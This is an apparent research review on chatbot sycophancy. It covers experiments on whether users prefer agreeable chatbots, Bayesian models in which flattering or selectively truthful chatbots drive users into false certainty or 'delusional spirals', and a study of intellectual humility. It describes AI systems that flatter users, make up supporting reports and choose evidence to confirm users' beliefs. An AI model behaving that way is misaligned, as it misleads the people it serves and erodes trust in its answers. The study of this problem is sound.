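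The same team's three-week trial suggests that this appeal can last. Participants generally said they would rather take a personal problem to friends and family than to the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. However, the conversations were scheduled every other day, so the trial couldn't show whether participants would have returned unprompted.

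Users may also fail to notice that they are rewarding agreement. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments on politics, participants enjoyed the chatbots mainly for their validation. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average*, participants tended to see the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. A user who gives a correction a thumbs-down may therefore be sincerely complaining about bias, and a developer who followed such complaints to remove bias would make the chatbot more agreeable. Cheng and colleagues found that, in conflicts, people called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one.

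Naveed and Fain included a default chatbot to learn how people feel about the chatbots they ordinarily use, which none of these comparisons shows. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no instructions about agreement. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy first, disagree where appropriate and stay respectful. The other two were told to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly.

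People rated the objective version lowest. On five-point scales, it scored 0.78 points below the default for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The default's ratings didn't differ significantly from those of either sycophantic version.

Yet the objective version was the most reliable of the four in separate tests without human participants. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version still ended with the right one 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the default and 8.7 per cent for the strongly sycophantic version. Without pressure, all four answered between 53 and 54.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly. The instructions therefore seem to have changed how consistently the model kept to a correct answer under pressure, while hardly affecting its underlying knowledge.

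Participants rated conversations about policy, where reasonable people disagree, and didn't see the reliability tests, in which the objective version resisted false claims. Their ratings therefore don't show that people dislike accuracy. Naveed and Fain also didn't vary tone separately from agreement, so people may have disliked the way the objective version disagreed. Respect fell the most, which fits that explanation.

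Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether people would like even more agreement than a default chatbot provides. After each chat about a decision, participants rated how useful and enjoyable the chat was on a five-point scale and said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task. The researchers acted on one of these chatbot choices for 1 per cent of participants, which gave everyone some reason to answer honestly. The more sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower than the default for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. Demand for it was 1.5 percentage points lower, though chance could plausibly explain that difference (p < 0.10).

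The results fit together better when arranged by how agreeable the alternative was.

| Study | More agreeable chatbot | Less agreeable alternative | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Told to approve | Told to disapprove | The approving one, by 0.61 points out of 7 for reuse |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, free choice | Sycophantic | Neutral and challenging | 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one |
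| Naveed and Fain | Default | Objective | The default, by 0.64 points out of 5 for satisfaction |
| Naveed and Fain | Mildly and strongly sycophantic | Default | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic | Default | The default, very slightly |

### Enough agreement, or ever more?

In the table, approval appears to rise as a chatbot goes from critical to about as agreeable as today's products, and then level off. Cheng and colleagues' result falls within the rise, because their approving chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do. Conlon and Schwardmann draw a similar conclusion from their own data and suggest that companies may already provide about as much validation as users want.

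The same study also compared two models, with half of the chats using GPT-4o and half using the newer GPT-5.2. People rated GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful and 0.12 points more enjoyable, and asked for it again about 5 percentage points more often. Each of these gains is more than twice as large as the corresponding loss from the extra sycophancy. A developer competing for those users would have done better to improve the model than to make it more flattering.

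The levelling-off is less certain for personal matters. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants mostly made decisions for money, and empty agreement is little help with those. People may want more validation after a quarrel, but none of these experiments let them compare a default chatbot with a more agreeable one in that situation. The closest evidence is from Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that a majority favoured the sycophantic chatbot. However, the alternatives were a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and participants might have preferred an ordinary one.

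Naveed and Fain's finding of no difference is also fairly imprecise. With 200 people divided among four versions, the margins of error on the satisfaction ratings were roughly a quarter of a point or more, so they could easily have missed a small preference for extra sycophancy.

The April 2025 update fits this reading less well. OpenAI's test users seemed to like a model that was noticeably more sycophantic than its predecessor, as we would expect if people did want ever more agreement. But they may have liked its other improvements, and many vocal users complained about the flattery after the full release. Users may also like flattery more at first than after a week of use. OpenAI hasn't published figures that would separate these explanations.

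If approval does level off, the incentive would mainly discourage developers from making chatbots less agreeable. Switching Naveed and Fain's chatbot from the default to the objective version lowered satisfaction by more than half a point, while switching to the strongly sycophantic version made no detectable difference. A developer who followed those ratings would have a clear reason not to adopt the more reliable version, but little reason to choose the most sycophantic one. The complaints about GPT-5's coldness are consistent with this, although they came from users who chose to speak up.

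People can also use a chatbot just as much when they like it less. In Naveed and Fain's discussions, people exchanged about as many messages with the objective version, which they liked less, as with the others (between 3.3 and 3.6 rounds per topic). *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper by Moore and colleagues on delusions associated with AI, reports that conversations were more likely to continue when the chatbot endorsed the user's delusions. This is only a correlation, and somebody absorbed in an idea will probably write more and give the chatbot more to endorse.

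If pressure towards agreement keeps growing, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for this trend in the replies of the 54 other models that had received their opening messages. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. The first few models were somewhat less one-sided than later ones, but the increase since 2024 has been small and could be due to chance (p = 0.136). At that rate, models would take about ten years to become as one-sided as the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot.

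The flat trend is reassuring for the behaviour they measured, which was the first reply to a message about an economic or social decision. That measure wouldn't detect a model that starts out balanced but gives in when the user objects, or one that becomes more flattering as it accumulates memories of a user. A version that a company withdraws within days would also barely affect the trend. Approval could still have an influence even if the trend is flat. Models could have reached the level of sycophancy that users like by 2024 and stayed there, or developers could have trained against sycophancy just enough to offset the effect of user ratings.

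### Do humble users want less agreement?

None of these results shows that people's preference for agreement varies with their intellectual humility. Cheng and colleagues measured personality, demographics, attitudes to AI and experience with it, but do not list a humility scale. None of the traits they measured significantly changed how much more people liked the approving chatbot. Agreeableness, a personality trait that involves being cooperative and trusting, was related to how people rated the chatbots in general, but not detectably to the difference in ratings between them. Ibrahim and colleagues measured humility in their three-week trial, but as something the chatbot might change.

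Humbler people may want more challenge from a chatbot, but asking them in a questionnaire wouldn't settle whether they do, because they could sincerely say yes and still press thumbs-up on the reply that agreed with them. Daniel, who asks what would show that he is wrong, would presumably be annoyed by a chatbot that just told him he was right, but he might be wrong about what he enjoys. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI, yet their own participants gave the objective chatbot the lowest ratings.

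If preferences differed by humility, ordinary approval training would average them. Suppose half of the raters are humble and prefer a reply that corrects them to one that agrees by 60 to 40, while the other half prefer agreement by 70 to 30. Then 55 per cent of all ratings favour agreement. A scoring model that doesn't account for who gave each rating would score agreement higher for everybody, including the humble half.

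The average also depends on who rates, and users who click thumbs-up may differ from those who don't rate. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly enjoyed the chats 0.49 standard deviations more than less frequent users did. Those regular users probably also supply most of a real chatbot's ratings, so a developer who relies on clicks would hear mostly from people who already like how the chatbot behaves.

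## Why can a careful reasoner still be misled by an agreeable chatbot?

A careful reasoner can do every calculation correctly and still become sure of something false, because she may be wrong about how the chatbot chose what to tell her. If it picked evidence to suit her and she treats that evidence as a fair sample, each reply makes her more confident without bringing her closer to the truth. Two formal models from 2026 show how this happens, and one comes with an experiment.

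### How much a supporting reply is worth

Both models use Bayesian updating, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 3 to 1 mean that a belief is three times as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 75 per cent. The rule is

odds after a reply = odds before × (chance of that reply if the belief is true ÷ chance of it if the belief is false).

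The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the reply is equally likely either way, so it should not change the user's belief.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth wonders whether a herbal tea helps her sleep, and starts at even odds. She asks a chatbot five times, and each time it describes a different study that supports the tea. An honest chatbot would describe a supporting study with probability 2/3 if the tea works and 1/3 if it doesn't. If Ruth trusts the chatbot to be honest, each reply doubles her odds, so after five replies they are 32 to 1 and she is 97 per cent sure that the tea works.

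Now suppose she thinks that half of all replies are automatic agreement. A supporting reply then has a probability of 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6 if the tea works, and 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3 if it doesn't. The ratio of these probabilities falls to 1.25. Five such replies raise her odds that the tea works to about 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. But if the chatbot always agrees, it would have given the same five replies about a useless tea, so they carry no information and she should still be at 50 per cent.

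The chatbot's disagreement is stronger evidence than its agreement. A chatbot that agrees automatically half the time describes an unfavourable study with probability 1/6 if the tea works and 1/3 if it doesn't. An unfavourable reply therefore halves Ruth's odds that the tea works, just as it would coming from an honest chatbot, and cancels about three agreements. Ruth should discount the chatbot's agreement but not its disagreement.

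### Why confidence can rise without progress

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a user who tells a chatbot her current hypothesis and asks for evidence. An unbiased chatbot ignores the hypothesis and draws examples from the world, while a sycophantic one draws examples as they would look if the hypothesis were true. The user can't tell the difference and updates her belief the same way in both cases.

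Ruth's belief settles on whichever hypothesis best fits the world if the chatbot's examples are unbiased, but on average it doesn't move if they are sycophantic. Suppose she gives the tea a 40 per cent chance of working and, as the model assumes, voices each view as often as she believes it. The sycophantic chatbot then produces a favourable study with probability 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 1/3, or 47 per cent. A favourable study raises her belief to 57 per cent and an unfavourable one lowers it to 25 per cent. The average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs, is exactly the 40 per cent she started with. If the tea were useless and the chatbot unbiased, the average would fall towards the truth, to about 36 per cent.

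This happens because the chatbot uses Ruth's own beliefs to generate the evidence, so each kind of reply appears exactly as often as she expected. Batista and Griffiths show that the corresponding terms in Bayes's rule cancel for any set of hypotheses.

Each person's belief can change a lot while the average stays the same. A user who keeps receiving examples drawn from one hypothesis becomes more and more certain of it. If 100 people start where Ruth did and talk for long enough, nearly all of them will become almost certain one way or the other. Since the average can't move, about 40 will be sure that the tea works and 60 that it doesn't, whether or not it actually does.

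The only mistake the user in this model makes is to assume that the chatbot gives her a representative sample of evidence from the world. She has no desire to be proved right and no habit of looking for evidence that supports her beliefs.

### The 2-4-6 experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" would typically try 8-10-12, hear that it fitted, and grow more confident. The rule was only that the numbers had to increase, so trying 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake.

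In the new version, the rule was "all three numbers must be even", and the chatbot, GPT-5.1, proposed the triples. The researchers recruited 557 people online and randomly assigned them to five groups, which differed in the chatbot's hidden instructions. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be correct. The chatbot then gave a new triple, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all.

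| What the chatbot did | Share who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers from a prepared list | 29.5% |
| Chose triples that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant, with no instruction on choosing triples | 11.8% |
| Chose triples that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the game in its default form | 5.9% |

Confidence rose by 9.5 points between the first and last rounds when the triples fitted the guess, and by 5.4 points with the default chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points when the triples did not fit the guess and by 56.8 points with random triples. Many people in the random group had therefore given up a wrong answer without finding the right one, which is still better than being sure of a wrong one.

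The difference between the default and random groups is large (23.6 percentage points, 95 per cent confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0) and hard to attribute to chance. The evidence for the other differences is weaker. Choosing triples to break people's guesses did not lead to significantly more discoveries than choosing triples to fit them (p = 0.14). The default group did worse than the group given triples chosen to break their guesses, but the difference was barely significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1 per cent gave no final confidence rating, against 1.8 per cent in the group given triples chosen to fit their guesses. Even if a similar share gave no final guess and all of them would have failed, the random group's success rate would still be about 25 per cent.

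Random triples helped more than triples chosen to prove people wrong, probably in part because a triple that contradicts one guess can still fit a similar one. In the study's example, 2-8-14 contradicts "increases by 2" but still goes up in equal steps, so the participant may move to "increases by the same amount". A random triple is more likely to contradict several patterns at once.

Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot behaves like one told to confirm the user's guess. The two chatbots led to similar outcomes, but possibly for different reasons. The default chatbot might offer everyone a triple like 4-6-8 because it is the obvious next example, whatever they had guessed. People would learn just as little, but sycophancy wouldn't be the reason. Comparing the triples it gave to participants with different guesses would show whether it was tailoring them to those guesses.

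People whose chatbot was told to praise them found the rule somewhat more often than people with the default chatbot, although with roughly 100 people per group that difference could be chance. This fits the earlier evidence that a chatbot's choice of evidence matters more than its flattery. The result also doesn't contradict the experiment with 30 economic decisions, in which a default chatbot slightly improved accuracy. In that experiment, the chatbot gave some arguments against the user's side, and people could also use their own knowledge. In the number game, the chatbot's triples were almost the only evidence, and none of them were false.

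### A conversation that feeds on itself

The second model follows a whole conversation. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built it in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* to explain reports of people who became certain of outlandish ideas after long exchanges with a chatbot.

In their example, a user is unsure whether vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, with probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of news, each of which is reassuring with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous. It then gives her a report, and she updates her belief. With a fixed probability, called the rate of sycophancy, the chatbot gives the report that best supports the opinion she just voiced, making it up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports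 it truthfully. She believes that it always picks at random and reports truthfully.

Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations in which vaccines are safe, but the user starts out thinking they are equally likely to be safe or dangerous. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 rates of sycophancy, and counted how many users at some point became at least 99 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, which they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

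A completely impartial chatbot almost never caused a delusional spiral. Spirals were already significantly more common at a sycophancy rate of just 10 per cent, and they kept rising until, with a chatbot that always flattered, half of all users ended up deluded. The figure reaches half because that chatbot backs whatever a user happens to say first, which makes her more likely to say it again, and she never receives the actual information.

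To test whether flattery, and not just falsehood, caused the spirals, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made up reports just as often but at random, regardless of what the user said. It caused spirals too, but fewer at every rate of fabrication. Random falsehoods push the user in both directions, so they build on each other less than flattering ones do. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) gives some support to the idea that user and chatbot influence each other. It found that a model with influence in both directions fitted recorded delusional conversations better than a one-way model.

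Chandra and colleagues then stopped the chatbot from lying but still let it choose which of the two true reports to pass on. There were fewer spirals, but their number still rose with sycophancy, and the increase was significant from a sycophancy rate of 10 per cent.

This happens because the chatbot can choose between two reports. If vaccines are safe, each report has a 40 per cent chance of being alarming, so the chance that at least one of the two is alarming is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64 per cent. A fully sycophantic chatbot will therefore give a user an alarming true report in 64 per cent of rounds if she says she is worried about vaccines. If she says they are safe, it will do so only when both reports are alarming, which happens in 16 per cent of rounds. Once she is more than about 71 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so often enough that the replies, on balance, push her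 further from the truth. Below that level, they tend to bring her back towards it.

The model is simple enough that the chance of a spiral can be calculated directly. Each reply multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so she reaches 99 per cent once she has had 12 more alarming replies than reassuring ones. The chances below are for a conversation of unlimited length, so the rates within 100 rounds should be the same or somewhat lower.

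| Rate of sycophancy | Chatbot may make things up | Chatbot may state only truths |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 50% | about 31% | about 6% |
| 100% | 50% | about 15% |

The percentages are not estimates of how many real users will become deluded. Chandra and colleagues chose the strength of the evidence, the length of the conversation and the number of reports arbitrarily, though they say the overall pattern doesn't depend much on these choices. They take 50 to 70 per cent as a rough rate of sycophancy for real models, based on an earlier test, but a real chatbot's agreement also varies with the topic and the question. The simulated user has no friends, doctor or search engine, which makes her easier to mislead than most people.

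### A user who suspects flattery

The last simulated user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, but not how often. She starts out treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. In each round she revises both her view of vaccines and her estimate of that rate, so a run of replies that match what she has just said makes her more suspicious.

Suspicion of the chatbot protected users well. The trade publication PPC Land notes that the researchers' charts for suspicious users stop at 1.5 per cent, while those for trusting users go up to 60 per cent. But when the rate of sycophancy was between 10 and 50 per cent, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. They became rarer again from 60 per cent upwards, because constant flattery is easy to notice.

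A chatbot limited to true statements caused more spirals into false belief in this user than one that could lie. Chandra and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is harder to detect when the chatbot selects truths. A chatbot that can make things up always agrees when it flatters, while one that can't will sometimes have to disagree, which makes it look fair.

Suspicion can also keep a user from learning the truth. When the chatbot flatters most of the time, the suspicious user learns to ignore it and stays close to 50 per cent. She avoids the false belief but doesn't find out that vaccines are safe. Real people may be less consistent. Newspapers reported the delusional conversations of two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them and carried on anyway. Experiments with warnings are a better guide than these two cases to how people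 usually react.

### Isn't a good reasoner right on average?

A Bayesian might object that an ideal reasoner should not be misled in this way. Someone who knows how the chatbot chooses its replies, and allows for it, is calibrated, meaning that 75 per cent of the things she is 75 per cent sure of are true.

The herbal tea example shows that this is correct. Suppose half of the chatbot's replies are automatic agreement. Among 1,000 people asking about a tea that works, about 402 will get five supporting replies in a row, compared with about 132 among 1,000 people asking about a useless one. Of these 534 people, 75 per cent are asking about a tea that works, which is what the suspicious Ruth concluded. The trusting Ruth is 97 per cent sure that the tea works, but she will be wrong in a quarter of such cases.

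Calibration also limits how often a spiral can occur. Take 100 people whose belief is true and 100 whose belief is false, all starting at even odds with a correct model of the chatbot. Because they are calibrated, those who become 99 per cent sure are right 99 times in 100. Only 100 people have a true belief, so no more than about one of the 100 with a false belief can ever become 99 per cent sure of it, however the chatbot selects its replies.

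The trusting users in the simulations go far beyond this limit, so their delusions must come from their mistaken model of the chatbot. They calculate perfectly but from a false assumption, so "ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title is a generous description. Chandra and colleagues argue that if even an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, the rest of us surely are too. For the high rates of delusion, this follows only if real people share the false assumption.

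A careful reasoner can still be misled by considering only the arguments a chatbot presents and overlooking what it leaves out, as many people probably do. In experiments that Benjamin Enke reports in *What you see*, a source chose what to show people partly according to what they already believed. A substantial share of participants judged only by what they were shown, and many of them did not think about the missing information. Chatbot users have even less to go on than these participants, since nobody tells them how the chatbot selects its arguments.

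The objection is weaker for a suspicious user, because she is calibrated on average across the rates of sycophancy she considered possible, but not necessarily at each one. If she overestimates the honesty of a chatbot that flatters 30 per cent of the time, she can become too confident. Her excessive caution with other chatbots offsets this only on average, which doesn't help someone who always uses the same chatbot.

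Someone with a goal can still steer the decisions of a well-calibrated reasoner. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a rational judge who knows exactly how the prosecutor investigates. Suppose 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. An investigation that revealed everything would lead to convictions in 30 per cent of cases. The prosecutor instead designs one that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. It incriminates 60 per cent of defendants, and half of those it incriminates are guilty. The judge correctly puts the probability of guilt for each incriminated defendant at 50 per cent and convicts them all.

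The judge's beliefs are accurate, but the prosecutor has doubled the number of convictions by choosing what the judge can learn. The prosecutor here commits to a method in advance. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds that, under certain conditions, a persuader who makes no such commitment and is free to withhold results can do just as well, even if the other person knows this. The comparison is loose because a chatbot trained to please isn't trained to promote a particular conclusion. But a user who fully understands its tendencies could likewise have well-calibrated beliefs and still make worse decisions than she would with impartial information.

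### Where users' traits might enter

Neither model includes intellectual humility, credulity or self-checking, and Batista and Griffiths' experiment didn't measure them. Matching these traits to parts of the models is an interpretation, but it yields testable predictions.

Humility could mean starting with a weaker belief. Suppose a humble user starts at even odds on the herbal tea and a stubborn one at 9 to 1 in its favour. After five honest replies against the tea, the humble user falls to 3 per cent and the stubborn one to 22 per cent. After five supporting replies, taken at face value, the humble user rises by 47 points, to 97 per cent, and the stubborn one by less than 10, to 99.7 per cent. A weak starting belief therefore makes people easier to correct but also easier to sway with flattery. It can even hurt someone who was right to begin with, since spirals were rarer when the simulated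 user started out more confident in the truth.

Humility may help more by changing what people ask. Suppose Daniel alternates between asking for evidence that vaccines are dangerous and evidence that they are safe, whatever he currently believes. The chatbot that picks among true reports will give him an alarming one 64 per cent of the time when he asks about danger and 16 per cent of the time when he asks about safety. The average is 40 per cent, the same as with an impartial chatbot, so in this model asking for both sides cancels the effect of the chatbot's selection. With a chatbot that always makes up what he wants to hear, he would learn nothing by alternating, but his belief would stay near 50 per cent.

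Credulous users may discount too little, like the trusting Ruth, who reaches 97 per cent when 75 is right. But the average user may discount too much. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or a small Llama model. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet people gave the AI's information only about 0.285 times the weight an ideal reasoner would have.

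If Ruth gave the chatbot's replies that weight in the tea example, each supporting reply would multiply her odds by 2 to the power of 0.285, or about 1.22, instead of doubling them, and five would take her to 73 per cent. By luck, this is almost right for a chatbot that agrees automatically half the time. But she would also stop at 73 per cent with an honest chatbot, when she should be at 97. And she would give too little weight to disagreement, which is the most informative thing a flattering chatbot can offer. General distrust of AI is therefore less useful than knowing when to discount its replies. The estimate is also an average over people answering test questions, so some people could still be very credulous, particularly on personal matters.

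We could model self-checking as evidence from outside the conversation. Suppose the tea is useless, and Ruth looks it up in a source that is right nine times in ten. If the source says the tea doesn't work, her odds that it works are divided by nine. If she had trusted five flattering replies, her confidence falls from 97 to 78 per cent, and she still believes in the tea. If she had discounted those replies and was only 75 per cent confident, it falls to 25 per cent. Whether the check changes her mind depends on how much she trusted the chatbot, so researchers should study self-checking and credulity together.

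Checking a belief against another source helps only if that source adds new information. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people count evidence twice when two sources repeat the same information. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show that this mistake can make even an informative AI harmful, whereas someone who allowed for the overlap would never expect to make worse decisions by listening to it. Suppose Ruth thinks the odds that a tea works are even, then reads a leaflet that doubles them. She asks a chatbot, which bases its answer on the same leaflet. If she treats the answer as independent confirmation, she will double the odds again and be 80 per cent sure that the tea works, when the leaflet justifies only 67 per cent.

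## Does intellectual humility protect users?

Nobody appears to have tested whether intellectual humility protects people from a sycophantic chatbot. Testing this would require measuring people's humility and then randomly assigning them to a more or less agreeable chatbot. The closest evidence is a small Polish study in which humbler students found pseudoscientific health advice less credible. This is encouraging, but the students were reading advice given to somebody else. There are also good reasons to expect humility to help in some conversations and hurt in others.

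### Two opposing predictions

Intellectual humility may protect a user because she holds her starting belief loosely and welcomes correction. *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026) used statements from Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse's scale, including one that a belief one is really confident in has very little chance of being wrong. The more people disagree with it, the humbler they score. Someone who disagrees strongly should be less impressed when a chatbot tells her she is right. Earlier research on falsehoods written by people also gives some support for this view. Rządeczka and colleagues cite studies that link humility to closer scrutiny of COVID-19 misinformation and less belief in conspiracy theories.

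Humility may also fail to protect users, because a humble user may defer to a confident chatbot. The same scale counts turning to others for expertise as humble, and the research that Rządeczka and colleagues cite also links humility to greater reliance on expert consensus. Relying on experts is a good habit, but a chatbot can sound like an expert even when it is wrong.

Research on advice offers mixed evidence on whether intellectual humility protects users. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* notes that people tend to discount advice when they are confident in their own judgement, and *Algorithm, expert, or both?* found the same pattern with advice from AI. For each additional point of confidence in their first decision, on a scale from 0 to 100, people were 0.49 percentage points less likely to change it. But people who scored higher on openness,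 one of the "Big Five" personality traits, relied on the advice less. Neither result is about humility itself, because openness is a different trait and a person can be unsure of one decision without being humble in general.

An example with invented numbers shows what each argument implies. Suppose a stubborn user is 90 per cent sure of a belief and two humble users are 60 per cent sure of it. The chatbot gives one confident reply. At full weight, the reply would multiply a user's odds by 4 if it agrees with the belief, or divide them by 4 if it disagrees. The stubborn user gives it half weight, so his odds change by a factor of 4 to the power of 0.5, or 2. One humble user defers and gives it full weight, so the factor is 4. The other scrutinises everything and gives it a quarter weight, so the factor is about 1.4.

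| User | Confidence before | After the chatbot agrees | After the chatbot disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 90% | 95% | 82% |
| Humble and deferential | 60% | 86% | 27% |
| Humble and sceptical | 60% | 68% | 51% |

When the chatbot agrees with a false belief, the deferential user's confidence in it rises by 26 points and the stubborn user's by only 5, but the stubborn user still ends up more confident. Humility therefore looks like a risk if researchers measure the change in confidence, but a protection if they measure final confidence.

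If the belief is true and the chatbot wrongly disagrees, the deferential user abandons it, the sceptical user ends up undecided, and only the stubborn user stays confident. Each user's final confidence is the same if the belief is false and the chatbot rightly disagrees, but then the deferential user has done best. Humility would therefore protect people reliably only if humble users gave good answers more weight than bad ones.

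In conversations about personal conflicts, a chatbot can flatter users by disagreeing with them. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and a chatbot that replies "You did what's right for you". A humble user seems more likely to voice such a doubt, and if she also defers to the chatbot's answer, she may drop the doubt even when she owes somebody an apology.

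### The Lublin study

Rządeczka and colleagues recruited 99 students aged 18 to 29 at Maria Curie-Skłodowska University in Lublin. The students first rated nine statements about their humility on health matters, such as "My sources of health information may not be the best." Each then read one of three randomly assigned dialogues in which a user asks an AI assistant about exercise and mental health.

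GPT-4 generated all three dialogues in the same format and at matched lengths. The accurate one explained how exercise affects stress hormones and helps the brain adapt. The moderately pseudoscientific one claimed that exercise "detoxifies the brain" and could completely replace psychotherapy for clinical depression. The strongly pseudoscientific one claimed that contracting muscles generate electromagnetic fields that realign neural pathways.

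The students rated the information's credibility from 1 to 7. The correlations below are between those ratings and the humility scores.

| Dialogue | Average credibility | Correlation with humility | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.30 | −0.04 | −0.38 to 0.31 |
| Moderately pseudoscientific | 3.73 | −0.39 | −0.64 to −0.06 |
| Strongly pseudoscientific | 3.36 | −0.46 | −0.69 to −0.14 |

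Students found both pseudoscientific dialogues less credible than the accurate one, but did not rate the two significantly differently. Within each pseudoscientific group, humbler students found the dialogue less credible. The average correlation across the two groups is about −0.43, with a confidence interval from about −0.61 to −0.20, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

This counts against the simplest version of the deference argument. If humble people believed whatever a confident source told them, the humbler students would have found the pseudoscience more credible. Skill at spotting AI doesn't explain their doubt either, because humility scores were almost identical among students who realised an AI was involved and those who thought both speakers were human.

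### Is the filter selective?

Rządeczka and colleagues conclude that humility works as a "selective cognitive filter", which lets accurate information through and holds back pseudoscience. The data support this only if the correlation for pseudoscience differs from the correlation for accurate advice. It isn't enough for one to be statistically significant and the other not.

The usual test is Fisher's method, which converts each correlation r into ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)). After this conversion, the margin of error depends only on the size of the group. The correlations of −0.04 and −0.46 become −0.04 and −0.50, a difference of 0.46. With 33 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(1/30 + 1/30), or 0.26. This gives

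z = 0.46 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 1.8,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07. For the moderately pseudoscientific dialogue, z is about 1.5 and p about 0.15. The method was designed for ordinary correlations, and adjusting it for the rank correlations in this study raises the p-values slightly, to about 0.08 and 0.16. The study therefore doesn't establish that humility works differently on accurate and inaccurate advice. It gives even less support to the researchers' suggestion that the effect was stronger for the more extreme pseudoscience, since a comparison of −0.39 with −0.46 gives a p-value of about 0.74.

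Rządeczka and colleagues report the first of these comparisons themselves but say the groups were too small for it. They instead base their claim on a regression that combines the two pseudoscientific groups and compares them with the accurate one. In that analysis, the relationship between humility and credibility did differ between the two kinds of content (p = 0.002).

Combining the groups is sensible, but it doesn't fully explain the much smaller p-value. If we average the two pseudoscientific correlations and compare the result with the accurate one, p is still about 0.06. A regression measures how many points credibility falls for each additional point of humility, and that number tends to be larger where ratings vary more, as they did for the pseudoscience. Regression is also usually more sensitive to a few extreme answers than rank correlation. The researchers chose rank correlations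 for their main analysis because the answers were skewed. They call the regression result suggestive rather than conclusive, which seems fair, although they state it more confidently in their abstract.

We therefore don't know whether humble students would also have doubted good advice more. The confidence interval for the accurate dialogue extends to −0.38, almost as strong as the correlation for moderate pseudoscience. If humility makes people doubt everything, humble users will resemble the sceptical user in the worked example, who is harder both to mislead and to correct.

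The questionnaire is another weak point. More than 70 per cent of students chose the highest answer on the questions about being open to new information and willing to change their views, so the study mostly compares students who describe themselves as humble with students who describe themselves as very humble. Yet about 60 per cent said they preferred health sources that confirm their beliefs to sources that challenge them. Some students who called themselves open-minded must therefore also have preferred confirmation, which is what a sycophantic chatbot offers.

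Health literacy, which the researchers didn't measure, could also have produced the correlations. A student who has studied biology may be both more aware of how much she doesn't know and quicker to recognise that muscles don't realign neural pathways. In that case, her knowledge, rather than her humility, would protect her. The study also used only one dialogue for each level of accuracy, so we can't tell whether the results would hold for other dialogues.

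Even if the filter is real, the study doesn't show that it works against sycophancy. The students only read a dialogue, so the assistant couldn't praise them, agree with their beliefs or give in when they objected. The researchers also didn't measure what students believed about exercise before and after reading, so the ratings show what they found credible but not whether they changed their minds.

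The students also didn't have to give up a cherished belief to reject the pseudoscientific muscle theory. A user who hears that she was right to walk out on her sister has a stronger motive to accept the answer. That answer may also contain nothing false, since a chatbot can mislead by giving only the arguments for one side. A humble user who is good at noticing bizarre claims may not notice that arguments are missing.

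### What the sycophancy experiments measured

The large experiments on sycophancy randomised how agreeable the chatbot was, but their published results don't show whether users' humility changed the effect. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure humility or actively open-minded thinking. The closest trait they recorded was openness.

In the live chat about real conflicts, openness was not significantly related to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues also do not list it among the traits that changed the approving chatbot's effect, even before correcting for the number of traits they tested.

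This null result is weak evidence about humility, because openness also covers things like imagination and an interest in art. The measure of openness was also crude, since the personality questionnaire had only ten questions for five traits.

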